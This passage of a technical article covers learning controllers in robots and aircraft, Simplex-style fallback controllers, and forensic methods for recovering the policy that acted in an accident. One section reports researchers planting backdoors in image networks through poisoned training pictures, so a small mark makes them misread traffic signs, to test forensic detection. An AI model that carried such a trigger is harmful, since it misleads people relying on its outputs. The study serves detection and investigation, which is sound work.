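But in a few simulations the limiter switched the network off too soon, almost immediately. This happened mostly during the most severe failures, when the pilot would have needed the network most. In flight, very aggressive pilot inputs caused the only safety disengagements, according to a presentation by NASA engineer Bosworth.

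Averaging prediction errors can hide a change. Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the rear wheels of a model car to reduce its grip. The reward fell by about 20% as the car slipped and spun, but the average prediction error barely changed, even though the error in turning speed had a clear peak. Separate thresholds for each sensor would catch more such changes but also cause more false alarms. A single three-standard-deviation check, made 20 times a second, would give about 190 false alarms an hour if the errors were independent and normally distributed. Real errors tend to come in clusters, so there would be fewer separate alarms.

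Parameter movement is no more reliable as a trigger. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports large weight changes during a frequency sweep, a test in which the pilot moves the stick back and forth faster and faster. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes's *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* describes a roll oscillation that a trigger on the roll weights would have missed, because those weights hardly moved while a dead zone made the network ignore small errors.

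Each false alarm that only makes a copy uses 40 kB on the inspection robot, so 190 of them take up less than 8 MB. Freezing learning or switching controllers because of a false alarm, however, may put the machine at risk. It therefore makes sense to copy after any trigger but to intervene in control only on stronger evidence, such as two triggers that agree.

### When freezing is dangerous

A damaged machine may be controllable only because it has adapted. To test this in flight, engineers changed how the NF-15B's canards, small wings in front of the main wing, responded to the angle of the oncoming air. More negative settings made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth measured the phase margin, the extra lag the control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable.

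| Canard setting | Phase margin without adaptation | Phase margin with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | 17.4° | 46.3° |

Bosworth calculated the right-hand column with the weights held at their average values during the frequency sweep, so these figures describe a controller that has learned and then stopped learning. Freezing the controller at −1.50 would keep the margin at about 46 degrees, while rolling back to the pre-failure weights would reduce it to about 17 degrees.

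Freezing a controller's weights too early can leave it only partly adapted. When Domberg and Schildbach reduced the speed of the motors in one hind leg of a simulated four-legged robot, the robot took about four minutes on average to walk stably again. Freezing after one minute would leave it with weights that suited neither the healthy leg nor the damaged one.

A fixed policy can perform badly after damage. In *MAVEN* (2026), a simulated four-rotor drone with an ordinary fixed policy completed 69% of random courses after losing 30% of its thrust, and 11% after losing 45%. Another fixed policy, trained on many variations of the drone, completed more than 96% at losses up to 45%, but only 31% beyond its training range. Engineers who want a fixed version to fall back on should therefore train or design it for the damage they expect.

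Continuing to learn can also be dangerous. When the NF-15B's pilot repeated the frequency sweep, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. Bosworth warned that the rising gain could eventually make the aircraft's structure vibrate.

In Bosworth and Williams-Hayes's tests with a jammed tail surface, adaptation generally improved pitch control but sometimes made roll control worse. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), one pilot rated precise formation flying 3 without adaptation but gave roll control a 7 with adaptation. The engineers traced the problem by putting the recorded weights into a model and changing them one at a time. Setting a single weight in the pitch network to zero made the roll response look normal again. They could not have done this if someone had reset the weights before copying them.

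Copying the controller's state before stopping or rolling back its learning removes most of the conflict between preserving evidence and keeping the machine safe. Once the copy is stored, a drone can keep adapting until it lands, as long as it keeps its update log. The inspection robot can stop moving and freeze its weights. If a machine cannot stop but its learning looks suspect, it can steer with frozen weights while a second set keeps updating but has no control.

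### Switching to a baseline controller

Engineers often build the switch according to the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor chooses between two controllers. A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, verified one takes over before the machine reaches a state from which it could not recover. Crenshaw (2008) traces this principle to computer scientist Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Engineers originally used Simplex to test new controllers and update running systems safely, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

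Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give a simple example, a simulated rover that drives through an obstacle field. Its baseline controller begins by braking. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

to stop. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s and a deceleration of 1.6 m/s², this is 0.2 metres. The rover must also stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and Phan and colleagues add 0.01 metres for blind spots between its sensors. The baseline controller therefore takes over if the neural network's next command would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres at top speed. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which prevents rapid switching back and forth.

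In the original Simplex designs, the complex controller stayed off until someone re-enabled it. This helps preserve evidence, provided that the controller also stops learning. Phan and colleagues' version instead retrains the complex controller, a neural network, for as long as the baseline controller is in charge. The network continues to output commands in shadow mode, a simulation predicts what each would have done, and the learner penalises the dangerous ones.

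The baseline controller took over in 456 of 10,000 simulated rover runs, and the network received 70,974 updates. This retraining cut the number of runs with a dangerous command from 100 to 8 in 1,000 tests without a baseline controller. For a simulated artificial pancreas with a deliberately undertrained network, that number fell from 1,000 to zero after 61 updates. An investigator who examined the pancreas network after retraining would find no trace of the fault that had caused the takeover.

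But the same design makes the record easy to keep. The weights never change while the network is in control, so saving a copy each time it takes over preserves every set of weights used for control. The rover's network has about 6,700 weights, or 27 kB, so one copy for each of the 456 runs would take up about 12 MB.

The log should also keep the learner's original commands, separately from its training data. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), Cao, Mao and colleagues replace unsafe actions in the learner's stored experience with the baseline controller's safe ones. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) favours training the learner on the baseline controller's actions while that controller is in charge, because this needs no simulation. Without a separate log, either method can make the learner's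 behaviour look safer than it was.

Switching controllers while the robot is moving has its own hazards. If the learned policy commands a turn of 14 degrees and the baseline controller commands 2, an instant switch makes the steering jump by 12 degrees. Spreading the change over steps of 1 degree, at 50 steps a second, takes about a quarter of a second, during which the robot still partly follows the suspect command. The NF-15B's pilot set limits of 0.5 g sideways and 2 g vertically for such jolts. Cao and colleagues run both controllers in parallel so that the baseline controller's command is ready immediately and its filters have recent readings.

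Gradually blending the two controllers can be worse than switching between them. If one commands 10 degrees left around a scaffold and the other 10 degrees right, their average steers straight into it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, give this kind of cancellation as one reason to prefer Simplex, which switches. They also note that overcautious estimates of where the baseline controller can recover cause needless switches. Their monitor, which can choose among several baseline controllers, took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

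A baseline controller's safety proof normally assumes a particular machine, so it may no longer hold once that machine is damaged. Timing also matters in an artificial pancreas, where the baseline controller can turn off the insulin pump but cannot remove insulin already in the body, so it has to take over before an overdose.

### Corrections that leave the base controller unchanged

After an accident, engineers will usually want to repair the policy, and should do so on a copy. Changing a network's weights to repair it can break behaviour that used to work. In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) tested a method that protects starting conditions from which a verification program has already proved that the controller succeeds. It repaired 81.4% of the failed regions for a simulated underwater vehicle, but only 23.5% in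 a simple test where a car must climb a hill.

In November 2026, Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, proposed leaving the original controller alone. Like the design in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, theirs adds corrections to a fixed base controller. Here, however, the corrections change only between episodes, such as complete runs of a movement:

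command = base command + correction

The correction is normally zero, and the robot then behaves exactly as the base controller dictates. Each update adds one recovery skill in four steps:

1. Push the simulated robot harder until the current controller fails.
2. Search for a correction that lets it recover.
3. Fit an entry rule that decides from the robot's observations when to use the correction. The rule must reject every state recorded in protected successful runs.
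4. Accept the skill only if the new controller recovers by itself and repeats all protected runs exactly.

If the new rule stays off at every recorded state, the controller gives the same command at the first step, which leads to the same next state and so on to the end of the run. This argument requires identical starting states and a simulation without randomness.

Li and colleagues tested two movements on each of two simulated humanoid robots. For each movement, they made two updates and then applied 48 pushes that they had kept out of training.

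| Robot and movement | Recoveries with the base controller | Recoveries after two updates |
|---|---|---|
| CMU humanoid, first movement | 5 of 48 | 33 of 48 |
| CMU humanoid, second movement | 22 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| G1 humanoid, dance | 20 of 48 | 33 of 48 |
| G1 humanoid, lunge | 13 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

Altogether, recoveries rose from 60 to 122 out of 192, and the final controllers lost none of the base controllers' successes. The first update for the dance lost one recovery, but the second restored it. The original acceptance criterion allowed no such losses, and Li and colleagues relaxed it after seeing this result. In two complete repetitions of the dance experiment, only the first update succeeded, raising recoveries from 25 to 29 in one and from 25 to 30 in the other. Both stopped because an update could target only pushes from which the base controller also failed to recover, so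 it could not repair damage caused by an earlier update.

Protecting old behaviour also had a drawback. Without the rule that excludes successful states, the controllers recovered from 33 other pushes but failed 11 that they had previously survived, for a total of 144. Eight of the 83 protected runs also no longer reached the end without the rule, and 46 stayed identical only because of it.

Every version consists of the same base controller and a short list of skills, which is the main advantage for an investigator. On the CMU humanoid, a new skill and its entry rule need only about 1,000 numbers, or 4 kB, so the operator can archive every version. The log also has to record which skill was active and the internal state. To roll back one update, an engineer removes the latest skill.

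If a correction is removed in the middle of a recovery, the base controller would have to take over while the robot is moving, in the kind of situation it had failed to handle. On the G1 humanoid, a limiter spreads the removal of even the largest correction over six control steps, or 0.12 seconds. This softens the jolt but does not make the base controller better at recovering.

All of these tests used a simulated, undamaged robot and at most one correction period per run. A robot that loses a motor while walking cannot wait for the next episode or repeat its old runs exactly to test an update. For now, the method suits improvements made between jobs better than emergency adaptation.

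## Recovering a policy that nobody saved

If a controller kept no snapshots, an investigator has to recover the acting policy from whatever survived the accident, such as the machine's working memory, a forgotten file or a record of its commands.

### What to secure first

Working memory normally loses its contents soon after the power goes off. If it holds the only copy of the inspection robot's weights, switching the robot off destroys them. If the robot stays on and keeps learning, it can overwrite them. The safest course is usually to stop the learning but keep the power on until someone has copied the memory.

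*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) recommends collecting the most short-lived data first, starting with the processor's registers and cache, then working memory, temporary files, disks, remote logs and archives. It warns against shutting a machine down before the collection is complete. It advises investigators to run copying tools from their own read-only media, since an intruder may have altered the machine's programs. It also recommends noting how far the machine's clock differs from the correct time.

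In a break-in, unplugging the network can trigger a hidden program that wipes the evidence. Pausing new releases at the server, as recommended earlier, protects a learning robot's weights without this risk.

After copying the memory, the investigator should search a copy of the disk for saved networks. *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* (Edwards, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) lists the file types that common programs use, such as .pt or .pth for PyTorch and .h5 for TensorFlow and Keras. A developer may have left such a file after a test. It shows the policy at the time of saving, so the investigator needs its date as well as its contents.

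### Copying memory that keeps changing

A memory image is a file with a copy of everything in working memory. *Defining Atomicity (and Integrity) for Snapshots of Storage in Forensic Computing* (2025) sets out three criteria for a good one, which Vömel and Freiling introduced in 2012:

- Correctness: the image holds every region exactly as it was when the tool copied it.
- Integrity: no region changed between the start of the copying and the moment the tool reached it.
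- Atomicity: if the image shows the effect of a change, it also contains the change itself.

Without atomicity, an image can mix weights from different updates, as a snapshot can when learning continues during the copy.

Most tools copy memory in blocks of 4 KiB, from the lowest address to the highest, while the system keeps running. Oliveri and Balzarotti (2025), in *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps*, simulated this on idle computers with 4 GiB of memory, allowing ten minutes per copy. They examined pointers, which are stored addresses of other data. In the operating system's own memory, up to 14.6% of pointers on Linux and 26.7% on Windows led to blocks that had changed after the tool copied the pointer but before it copied the block. The figure for VxWorks, a system common in industrial devices, was 11.2%.

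These figures don't cover neural networks, but the same problem can affect their weights. The robot's 10,000 weights fill about ten blocks. If two of those blocks lie 1 GiB apart, a tool working at this speed reaches the second block 2.5 minutes after the first, which is 7,500 updates later at 50 updates a second.

Stopping all activity while memory is copied solves the problem. In *As if Time Had Stopped* (2023), Ottmann, Cengiz and colleagues wrote a program that kept changing 100 items in memory and stamped each with the number of its latest change. They ran it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that its host can pause. All ten memory images taken while the machine was paused were consistent. Of the images taken while it was running, seven of ten were inconsistent when the machine was busy, and five of ten when it had little else to do.

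A robot's computer is rarely a virtual machine, but freezing its learner keeps the weights consistent while they are copied. A designer could also have every update change all the weights and stamp each block with the update's number. An investigator could then immediately recognise a copy that mixes blocks from different updates.

The destination of the image matters too, because copying uses memory. On a Linux machine with 1 GiB of memory, Oliveri and Balzarotti found that saving the image to a disk in the ordinary way wrote to about 249,000 of the 262,144 blocks of memory, while sending it over the network wrote to only 488. An investigator who hopes to find older weights in memory that the learner has released should therefore send the image over the network.

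### Finding a network in a memory image

A memory image contains billions of bytes, with no label to show which ones are weights. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, describe a program that finds a neural network among them and runs it on another computer. It handles networks written in Python with TensorFlow or PyTorch, two widely used software frameworks. The recovery has six steps:

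1. The investigator copies the machine's main memory, then the memory of its graphics chip if the network runs there.
2. AI Psychiatry finds the Python program in the main-memory image and, within it, the garbage collector, which keeps track of the objects in use.
3. It goes through these objects until it finds one built like a neural network, the model object.
4. It follows the model object to each layer and notes the layer's name, its shape and which chip holds its weights.
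5. It matches each layer to its tensors, the arrays that hold the weights.
6. It builds an empty network of the same structure on the laboratory computer and fills in the recovered weights.

The fifth step is the hardest. In PyTorch, pointers lead directly from the layers to their tensors. In TensorFlow, some of these pointers are missing, so AI Psychiatry searches memory for tensors with the right name and shape. It rejects candidates that have broken pointers or that the original program had already released, 849 of them in one memory image.

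The graphics chip's memory is harder to read because it holds the weights as plain rows of numbers, and only the main memory shows where each row starts and how long it is. For a first layer with the shape 3 × 3 × 3 × 32, for example, AI Psychiatry follows the pointer in main memory and reads 864 numbers from the graphics chip's memory image. An investigator therefore needs copies of both memories to recover a working network.

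Oygenblik and colleagues made the second image by writing to a special channel that the graphics software opens when the program starts. This stops the program and saves the chip's memory as it was at that moment, so copying delays cannot mix different updates. If the program stops halfway through an update, the image could still contain some layers from before the change and others from after it. The stop also halts the controller if it runs in the same program, so the machine must then be at rest or under another controller.

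### How well it worked

The main test covered five types of network, each in three versions of TensorFlow and three of PyTorch, for 30 models in all. The largest had about 94.6 million weights. AI Psychiatry recovered every layer and every weight, which Oygenblik and colleagues report as 100% accuracy. Each recovered network had the same test score as the original, to a tenth of a percentage point. Recovery took between 74 seconds and almost six hours, and was usually much faster for PyTorch.

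As with replays, equal scores do not prove that two networks are identical. Comparing hashes of the running network's weights and the recovered copy's weights would be a stricter test.

Recovering the weights also allows more thorough tests. In a simulated investigation of a self-driving car, Oygenblik and colleagues used altered training images to give networks a backdoor, so that a small mark made them mistake one traffic sign for another. A test that used the recovered weights found the backdoor in every affected network, in about an hour and a half each, while a test that could only send inputs and observe outputs took around two days each and found none.

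The method works only if the controller uses a standard framework that nobody has disguised and the investigator can copy the controller's memory. Some chips keep weights in a protected area that ordinary copying tools cannot read. According to the software guide by Oygenblik and colleagues, the investigator also needs a profile that describes how the system's version of Linux arranges data in memory.

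Many small controllers run a compiled program without Python, so AI Psychiatry would not work on them without changes. But their memory may be easier to read. If the manufacturer kept the file that lists where the compiler placed each variable, an engineer can read the weights from those addresses through the chip's debugging port.

AI Psychiatry looks for a network's layers. Programs often keep the controller's internal state and the optimiser's averages in other objects, so the investigator may have to search for them separately.

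### Recovering the code as well: Zen

Weights are of little use without the code that applies them. A manufacturer may have added its own type of layer, which a laboratory copy of the standard framework cannot run. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, Zen, that recovers the code for such layers from the same memory image.

Python keeps a compiled form of each function in memory while a program runs. Zen collects these functions and selects the ones that the network's layers use. It then compares the network's code and structure with a library of publicly available models to find the one the manufacturer started from. The investigator installs that public model, and Zen changes or adds the functions that differ.

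One test used a customised network that recognises objects in drone images. The memory image contained 59,054 functions, of which 342 belonged to the network. Zen identified the public model YOLOv5 as the network's origin, then changed three functions and added eight. The recovered network had the same detection score as the original.

The researchers tested seven public models and 14 customised versions of them, with up to eight billion weights. Zen found the right origin for all 21 and got them all running, with at most tiny differences in performance. Only one of the 14 customised versions would have run from its weights and structure alone. But the library contained the origin of every model in the test. If a manufacturer wrote its controller from scratch, Zen would have no original model to work from. Zen also works only with Python so far, and the tests did not include networks that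 were still learning.

If the manufacturer cooperates and has kept the exact source code, the investigator does not need Zen.

### A late image holds a later policy

AI Psychiatry recovers the network that exists when someone copies the memory. In Georgia Tech's 2024 announcement, *The Sherlock Holmes of AI*, Oygenblik said that "a memory image would capture all those changes that occur during a runtime". The image captures the combined result of those changes, but not the intermediate versions of the network.

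In a second test, Oygenblik and colleagues let two networks learn continuously and took ten images of each, five minutes apart. Shortly before the fifth image, they began mixing backdoored pictures into the training data. In the fourth image, the mark almost never fooled either network. In the fifth, it fooled one 97.9% of the time and the other every time, although their accuracy on normal pictures had hardly changed.

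Suppose a car with one of these networks had misread a sign and had an accident at the time of the fourth image, and an investigator had copied its memory five minutes later. AI Psychiatry would have recovered the later network perfectly. The investigator would then have found a backdoor and probably blamed it for the accident, although the network that misread the sign didn't have one.

An image taken after an accident can still reveal a lasting fault, although it cannot show when the fault arose. After both networks went back to clean data, the backdoor remained in the last two images of each.

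If the controller stopped learning on impact, the time of the memory image matters less, because the robot's weights at eleven would be the same as those just after the collision at ten. If it kept learning, the tensors that AI Psychiatry rejects might be worth examining more closely, because released memory sometimes holds older copies. It is unknown whether any of the rejected tensors in these tests contained earlier weights.

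### Estimating weights from recorded commands

If the robot has lost power, there may be no memory left to copy. But its operator may have a recording of its inputs and commands. An engineer who knows the controller's structure can then look for weights that would have produced those commands.

Suppose the robot has two forward-facing distance sensors with readings x₁ and x₂, and its command is

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

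The usual method, least squares, chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors over all records:

Σ (u − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)²

If readings of (1, 2) produced a command of 1.8 and readings of (2, 1) produced 1.2, the only weights that fit both are 0.2 and 0.8. A third record can check the result. Readings of (3, 1) should produce 1.4. If the recorded command was very different, either the assumed structure is wrong or the weights changed between records.

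Now suppose the robot drove along a flat wall, so that the two sensors always agreed, and the command always equalled their shared reading. Weights of (0.2, 0.8) fit every record perfectly, but so do (0.7, 0.3) and any other pair that adds up to 1, and a longer recording of the same wall would not rule any of them out. At the edge of the scaffold, where the readings change to (2, 0), the first pair gives a command of 0.4 and the second gives 1.4.

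The formula for the least-squares solution makes this problem visible. If X is a table with one row of inputs per record, the solution is

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀu

where u is now the list of all commands. For readings of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), all four entries of XᵀX are 14. Its determinant is 14 × 14 − 14 × 14 = 0, so it has no inverse and there is no unique solution. An investigator should check this before trusting any estimate, because some software returns one of the many solutions without a warning.

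The weights are also hard to recover when the inputs are almost equal. If the log rounds commands to the nearest 0.01, the rounding error can be as large as 0.005. When the two readings differ by only 0.01, a single record then leaves each weight uncertain by 0.5 in either direction, even if the sum of the weights is known exactly.

An old set of weights can sometimes show which weights the robot has now. The plain update rule changes each weight in proportion to its input, so equal inputs change both weights by the same amount. If the robot left the factory with weights of (0.1, 0.7) and has learned only from equal readings since, the second weight must still be 0.6 larger than the first. Of the pairs that add up to 1, only (0.2, 0.8) meets this condition.

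### When the weights change during the recording

Averaging over many records reduces the effect of rounding, but a learning controller changes while the records accumulate. In the earlier worked replay, θ went from 0.500 through 0.480, 0.380 and 0.390 to 0.330. If the investigator had one command from each stage, all with the same input, least squares would give the average, 0.416. The estimated command at the swerve would then be 4.16 instead of 3.30. With a single parameter, dividing the last command by its input would give a better estimate.

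If the log also contains the measurements from which the robot learned, the investigator can avoid this averaging. For the update rule in the worked replay, every later value of θ depends on the starting value in a known way. After the four updates, it is

θ = 0.377·θ(start) + 0.142

The investigator can write a similar equation for each stage and use all the commands to estimate one fixed number, θ(start). Replaying the updates from that estimate gives the acting parameter.

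Even a poor guess at the starting value may be enough if the learning was contracting. Guessing 0 instead of 0.500 gives 0.142 after the four updates, still far from the correct value of 0.330. But after 20 updates of the same kind, the error would shrink from 0.5 to less than 0.004.

Networks with hidden layers are much harder to estimate. Estimating a network with 10,000 weights and one command per step takes at least about 10,000 records. At 50 steps a second, that is 200 seconds of driving, during which the learner would have made 10,000 updates. Least squares also becomes a search that can stop at different solutions depending on where it starts.

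Some of these solutions produce the same policy. For example, swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections changes the order of the weights but not the policy. Other solutions agree on every recorded input but disagree elsewhere, as the two pairs of weights did at the scaffold. An investigator can search for several solutions and run each on the inputs from the accident, as with snapshots from before and after it. If the solutions disagree, the recording does not identify the policy well enough.

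If the recording contains only commands that have passed through a safety filter, a turn at the filter's limit shows only that the policy's original command was at least that sharp. There are more unknowns to estimate if the controller adds random variation to its commands or has a memory of earlier inputs.

### Running updates backwards

Sometimes the current weights and a log of recent updates survive, but no earlier snapshot does. The investigator can then try to undo the updates one by one, starting from the current weights.

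This is easy if the log contains each error e and input φ. The forward rule subtracted η·e·φ, so the investigator adds it back:

θ(old) = θ(new) + η·e·φ

In the worked replay, the last update subtracted 0.060. Adding this to the final value of 0.330 gives 0.390, the value before that update. Undoing the other three updates in the same way gives 0.500.

If the log contains measurements y instead of errors, the investigator has to solve the forward rule for the old value:

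θ(old) = (θ(new) − ηφy) / (1 − ηφ²)

For the last update, φ was 1.5 and y was 0.185, which gives (0.330 − 0.02775) / 0.775 = 0.390, as before. The divisor is the factor c from the discussion of replay. When c is less than 1, an update shrinks differences, so reversing it enlarges any error in the surviving value. Going back through all four updates multiplies an error by about 2.7.

The table shows how an initial error of 10⁻⁷ grows at 50 updates a second if each update has the same factor.

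| Factor c per update | After going back 2 seconds | After going back 20 seconds | After going back an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0023 | Useless |
| 0.9 | 0.0038 | Useless | Useless |

An investigator who has the robot's weights at eleven is therefore unlikely to be able to calculate those at ten from measurements alone, even if every measurement is correct. If ηφ² is exactly 1, c is zero and the value after a single update depends only on the measurement, so no calculation can recover the old value.

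If c is greater than 1, differences grow in a forward replay and shrink in a backward one, so replaying backward can be more accurate for some networks over short periods.

A network with hidden layers adds another difficulty, because its gradient depends on the old weights, which the investigator is trying to find. The investigator can start by guessing that the old weights equal the new ones, then calculate the gradient, correct the guess and repeat. For the last update in the worked replay, this gives 0.377, 0.387 and 0.389, and soon settles at 0.390. With a high learning rate, however, the guesses may never settle, or several old values may lead to the same new one.

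Adam calculates each update from its running averages, and the latest averages are still in memory. An investigator who recovers them, along with the learning rate and the number of updates, can undo the most recent update without any log. Going back further requires the averages from before that update. To recover those, the investigator has to subtract the newest gradient's share and, with the usual settings, divide the remainder of one average by 0.9. After 100 steps back, these divisions have enlarged an error in that average by a factor of about 38,000.

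Limits and resets can make the calculation impossible. If the rocket's gain is at its lower limit of 0.5, it may have been there for one step or for a thousand. Once FLAIR deletes its data points, nobody can calculate them from the remaining model.

### Recoveries after real accidents

The published cases of recovered networks come from laboratories. The car crash in *AI Psychiatry* is hypothetical, and so is the drone investigation in *Achieving Zen*. Edwards and colleagues also use a hypothetical case, in which a network that advises on surgery suddenly starts making bad decisions.

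These works do not establish whether an investigator has ever restored a neural controller that was learning online when a real accident happened. In the Georgia Tech announcement, Brendan Saltaformaggio, one of the researchers behind both programs, said that before their work "there was no technique available" for finding such clues at a "crime scene". That makes an earlier recovery from a memory image unlikely, but a manufacturer could have used a saved copy or rebuilt the controller from design documents without publishing the result.

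## Checking that the recovered policy is the one that acted

A replay, a memory image or an estimate gives the investigator a candidate for the acting policy. Five tests can show how far to trust it:

1. Check that the files are intact and belong to this machine.
2. Align the clocks of all the recordings.
3. Compare the candidate's commands with the recorded ones, before and during the accident.
4. Repeat the comparison on an interval that played no part in the reconstruction.
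5. Search for other policies that fit the records equally well.

The order matters because an error in the files or clocks can make the right policy fail the later tests, or the wrong one pass.

### Files and clocks

The investigator recomputes the hash of each snapshot and log and compares it with the copy of the hash that someone else holds. A match doesn't show that the controller was using the snapshot's parameters when it issued the command, so the serial number in the snapshot also has to match the one logged with the command.

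The software version needs the same check. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash gives the car's software version, 2018.071.3p1, and notes that Uber's other Volvo test cars ran on the same system. Uber supplied a summary of the data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of the sensor and vehicle recordings. An investigator who depends on the operator for data should also ask for the raw files and their hashes.

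The car had several recorders, some from Uber and some from Volvo, according to NTSB's final report. If separate recorders register the same event, an investigator can use it to align their clocks. Suppose an impact appears at 10:00:03.2 in one log and at 10:00:03.7 in another. The investigator shifts one log by half a second, then checks a second shared event, such as a hard stop ten minutes earlier. If the original timestamps for that event differ by only 0.4 seconds, one clock runs faster than the other and the correction has to change with time.

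Clocks are sometimes too inaccurate to establish the order of events. An expert panel spent months investigating the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that many events happened within a very short time and that not all the data had time stamps accurate enough to put them in sequence. For a controller that updates 50 times a second, a clock error of 0.1 seconds leaves five updates in doubt, and the investigator has to test a separate candidate policy for each.

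### Two candidates for one swerve

In the earlier replay, the robot multiplied its input by a parameter θ, which fell from 0.500 to 0.330 over four updates at a learning rate of 0.1. Suppose the settings file gives a rate of 0.05, but a technician remembers raising it to 0.1. Candidate A is the replay at 0.1, and candidate B is the replay at 0.05, which ends with θ at 0.415.

The updates took effect four, three, two and one seconds before the swerve, and there were no others in the preceding half minute. A recorder in the steering motor stored the commands with an error of at most 0.10 degrees.

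| Seconds before the swerve | Input | Recorded command | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 6 | 3.04 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3.5 | 3 | 1.49 | 1.44 | 1.47 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2.70 | 2.64 | 3.32 |
| 0 | 10 | 3.26 | 3.30 | 4.15 |

In the first six rows, both candidates stay within the recorder's error, and B is slightly closer on average. In the last two rows, B is off by 0.62 and 0.89 degrees, while A is never off by more than 0.07, so B is not the policy that acted.

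An average over the whole recording could hide this. At 50 commands a second, half a minute contains 1,500 commands, and if B fails only after the fourth update, it still matches about 97% of them. The investigator should therefore report the largest error and when it occurred, as well as the average.

The same table shows why the investigator checks the clocks before testing the candidates. If the motor's clock were half a second off, the investigator might match the final recorded command, 3.26, to the input of 8 instead of 10. Candidate A would then predict 2.64 and fail, and candidate B would predict 3.32 and pass.

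Many recorders have a typical error rather than a maximum error. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, even the right policy would miss by more than 0.10 on about 70 of the 1,500 commands. Those misses should be scattered and go in both directions. A run of misses in the same direction just before the accident suggests that the policy or the clock is wrong.

### Testing on data not yet used

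The investigator used the last second of commands to choose between two learning rates, so those commands can't independently confirm the choice. But the robot kept driving and learning until eleven. If the log covers that period, the investigator can replay the later updates at a rate of 0.1 and check whether the resulting commands still match the logged ones. A snapshot saved after the swerve would allow a stricter test, because the investigator could compare the replayed parameters with the saved ones.

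This test matters even more when the investigator estimated the weights from commands. A third record was enough to check the earlier two-weight example. In a real recording, however, it is best to set aside a whole interval, because at 50 commands a second a single record is almost identical to its neighbours.

The interval should also contain situations like the accident. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down in cruise, injuring at least 119 people. *In-flight upset*, the report by Australia's transport accident investigators (ATSB), concludes that the algorithm for processing the wing's angle to the air was generally very effective but could not handle multiple false spikes, 1.2 seconds apart, from one unit. This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, according to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas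 nose dive* (2011). A copy of the algorithm without that flaw would probably have matched the original on almost any other flight.

### Searching for rivals

More than one candidate may pass these tests. To look for others, the investigator varies whatever the evidence leaves open, such as the learning rate, the last update to take effect, or the order of the entries. The alternatives worked out earlier for the robot gave commands of 3.90 (stopping one update too soon), 3.50 (clipping the gradients) and 3.41 (replaying the measurements in reverse order). All three fail, because the command at the swerve was between 3.16 and 3.36, given the recorder's error.

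A slightly different learning rate would still pass the check. The last two records together are consistent with any θ between 0.325 and 0.336, which corresponds to learning rates from about 0.097 to 0.103. With any θ in this range, the controller would have commanded between 3.25 and 3.36 degrees at the swerve, so the remaining uncertainty about θ hardly affects what the investigator can say about that moment.

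For a larger controller, a computer can search for the rivals that differ most on a question of interest. If π(x) is a policy's command for input x, uᵢ are the recorded commands and ε is the recorder's error, the search looks for the largest and smallest values of

π(x*)

among policies that satisfy |π(xᵢ) − uᵢ| ≤ ε for every record. The input x* describes the situation in question, for example the scaffold a metre further away. If the two values are close, the records answer the question. For a neural network, the search may miss a rival, so a narrow range is good evidence but not proof.

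### Same commands, different parameters

Suppose a controller multiplies an error by a fixed gain of 2, and a learned weight adds another 0.5 times the same error. A second controller with a fixed gain of 2.5 and a learned weight of zero would issue the same commands. Several learned weights in NASA's NF-15B added a parallel path in this way and left the fixed gains unchanged. Bosworth notes that adding such a path is mathematically equivalent to changing the gains.

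An investigator who only wants to know what the machine would have done with a slightly different input can ignore the difference. But resetting the learned part lowers the first controller's total gain to 2 and leaves the second's at 2.5. The difference also matters for continuing the replay, because the same learning rule may change the two controllers differently, and for deciding whether the learning or the original design was at fault.

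The NF-15B's roll oscillation is a real example. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found two weight changes that each restored a normal roll response in the model. One set the pitch-network weight mentioned earlier to zero, and the other strengthened a roll-network weight from −0.15 to its limit of −0.50. The first change made the pilot's sideways stick movement affect pitch more, while the second had no apparent drawback. Someone who compared only the roll response could have mistaken one set of weights for the other.

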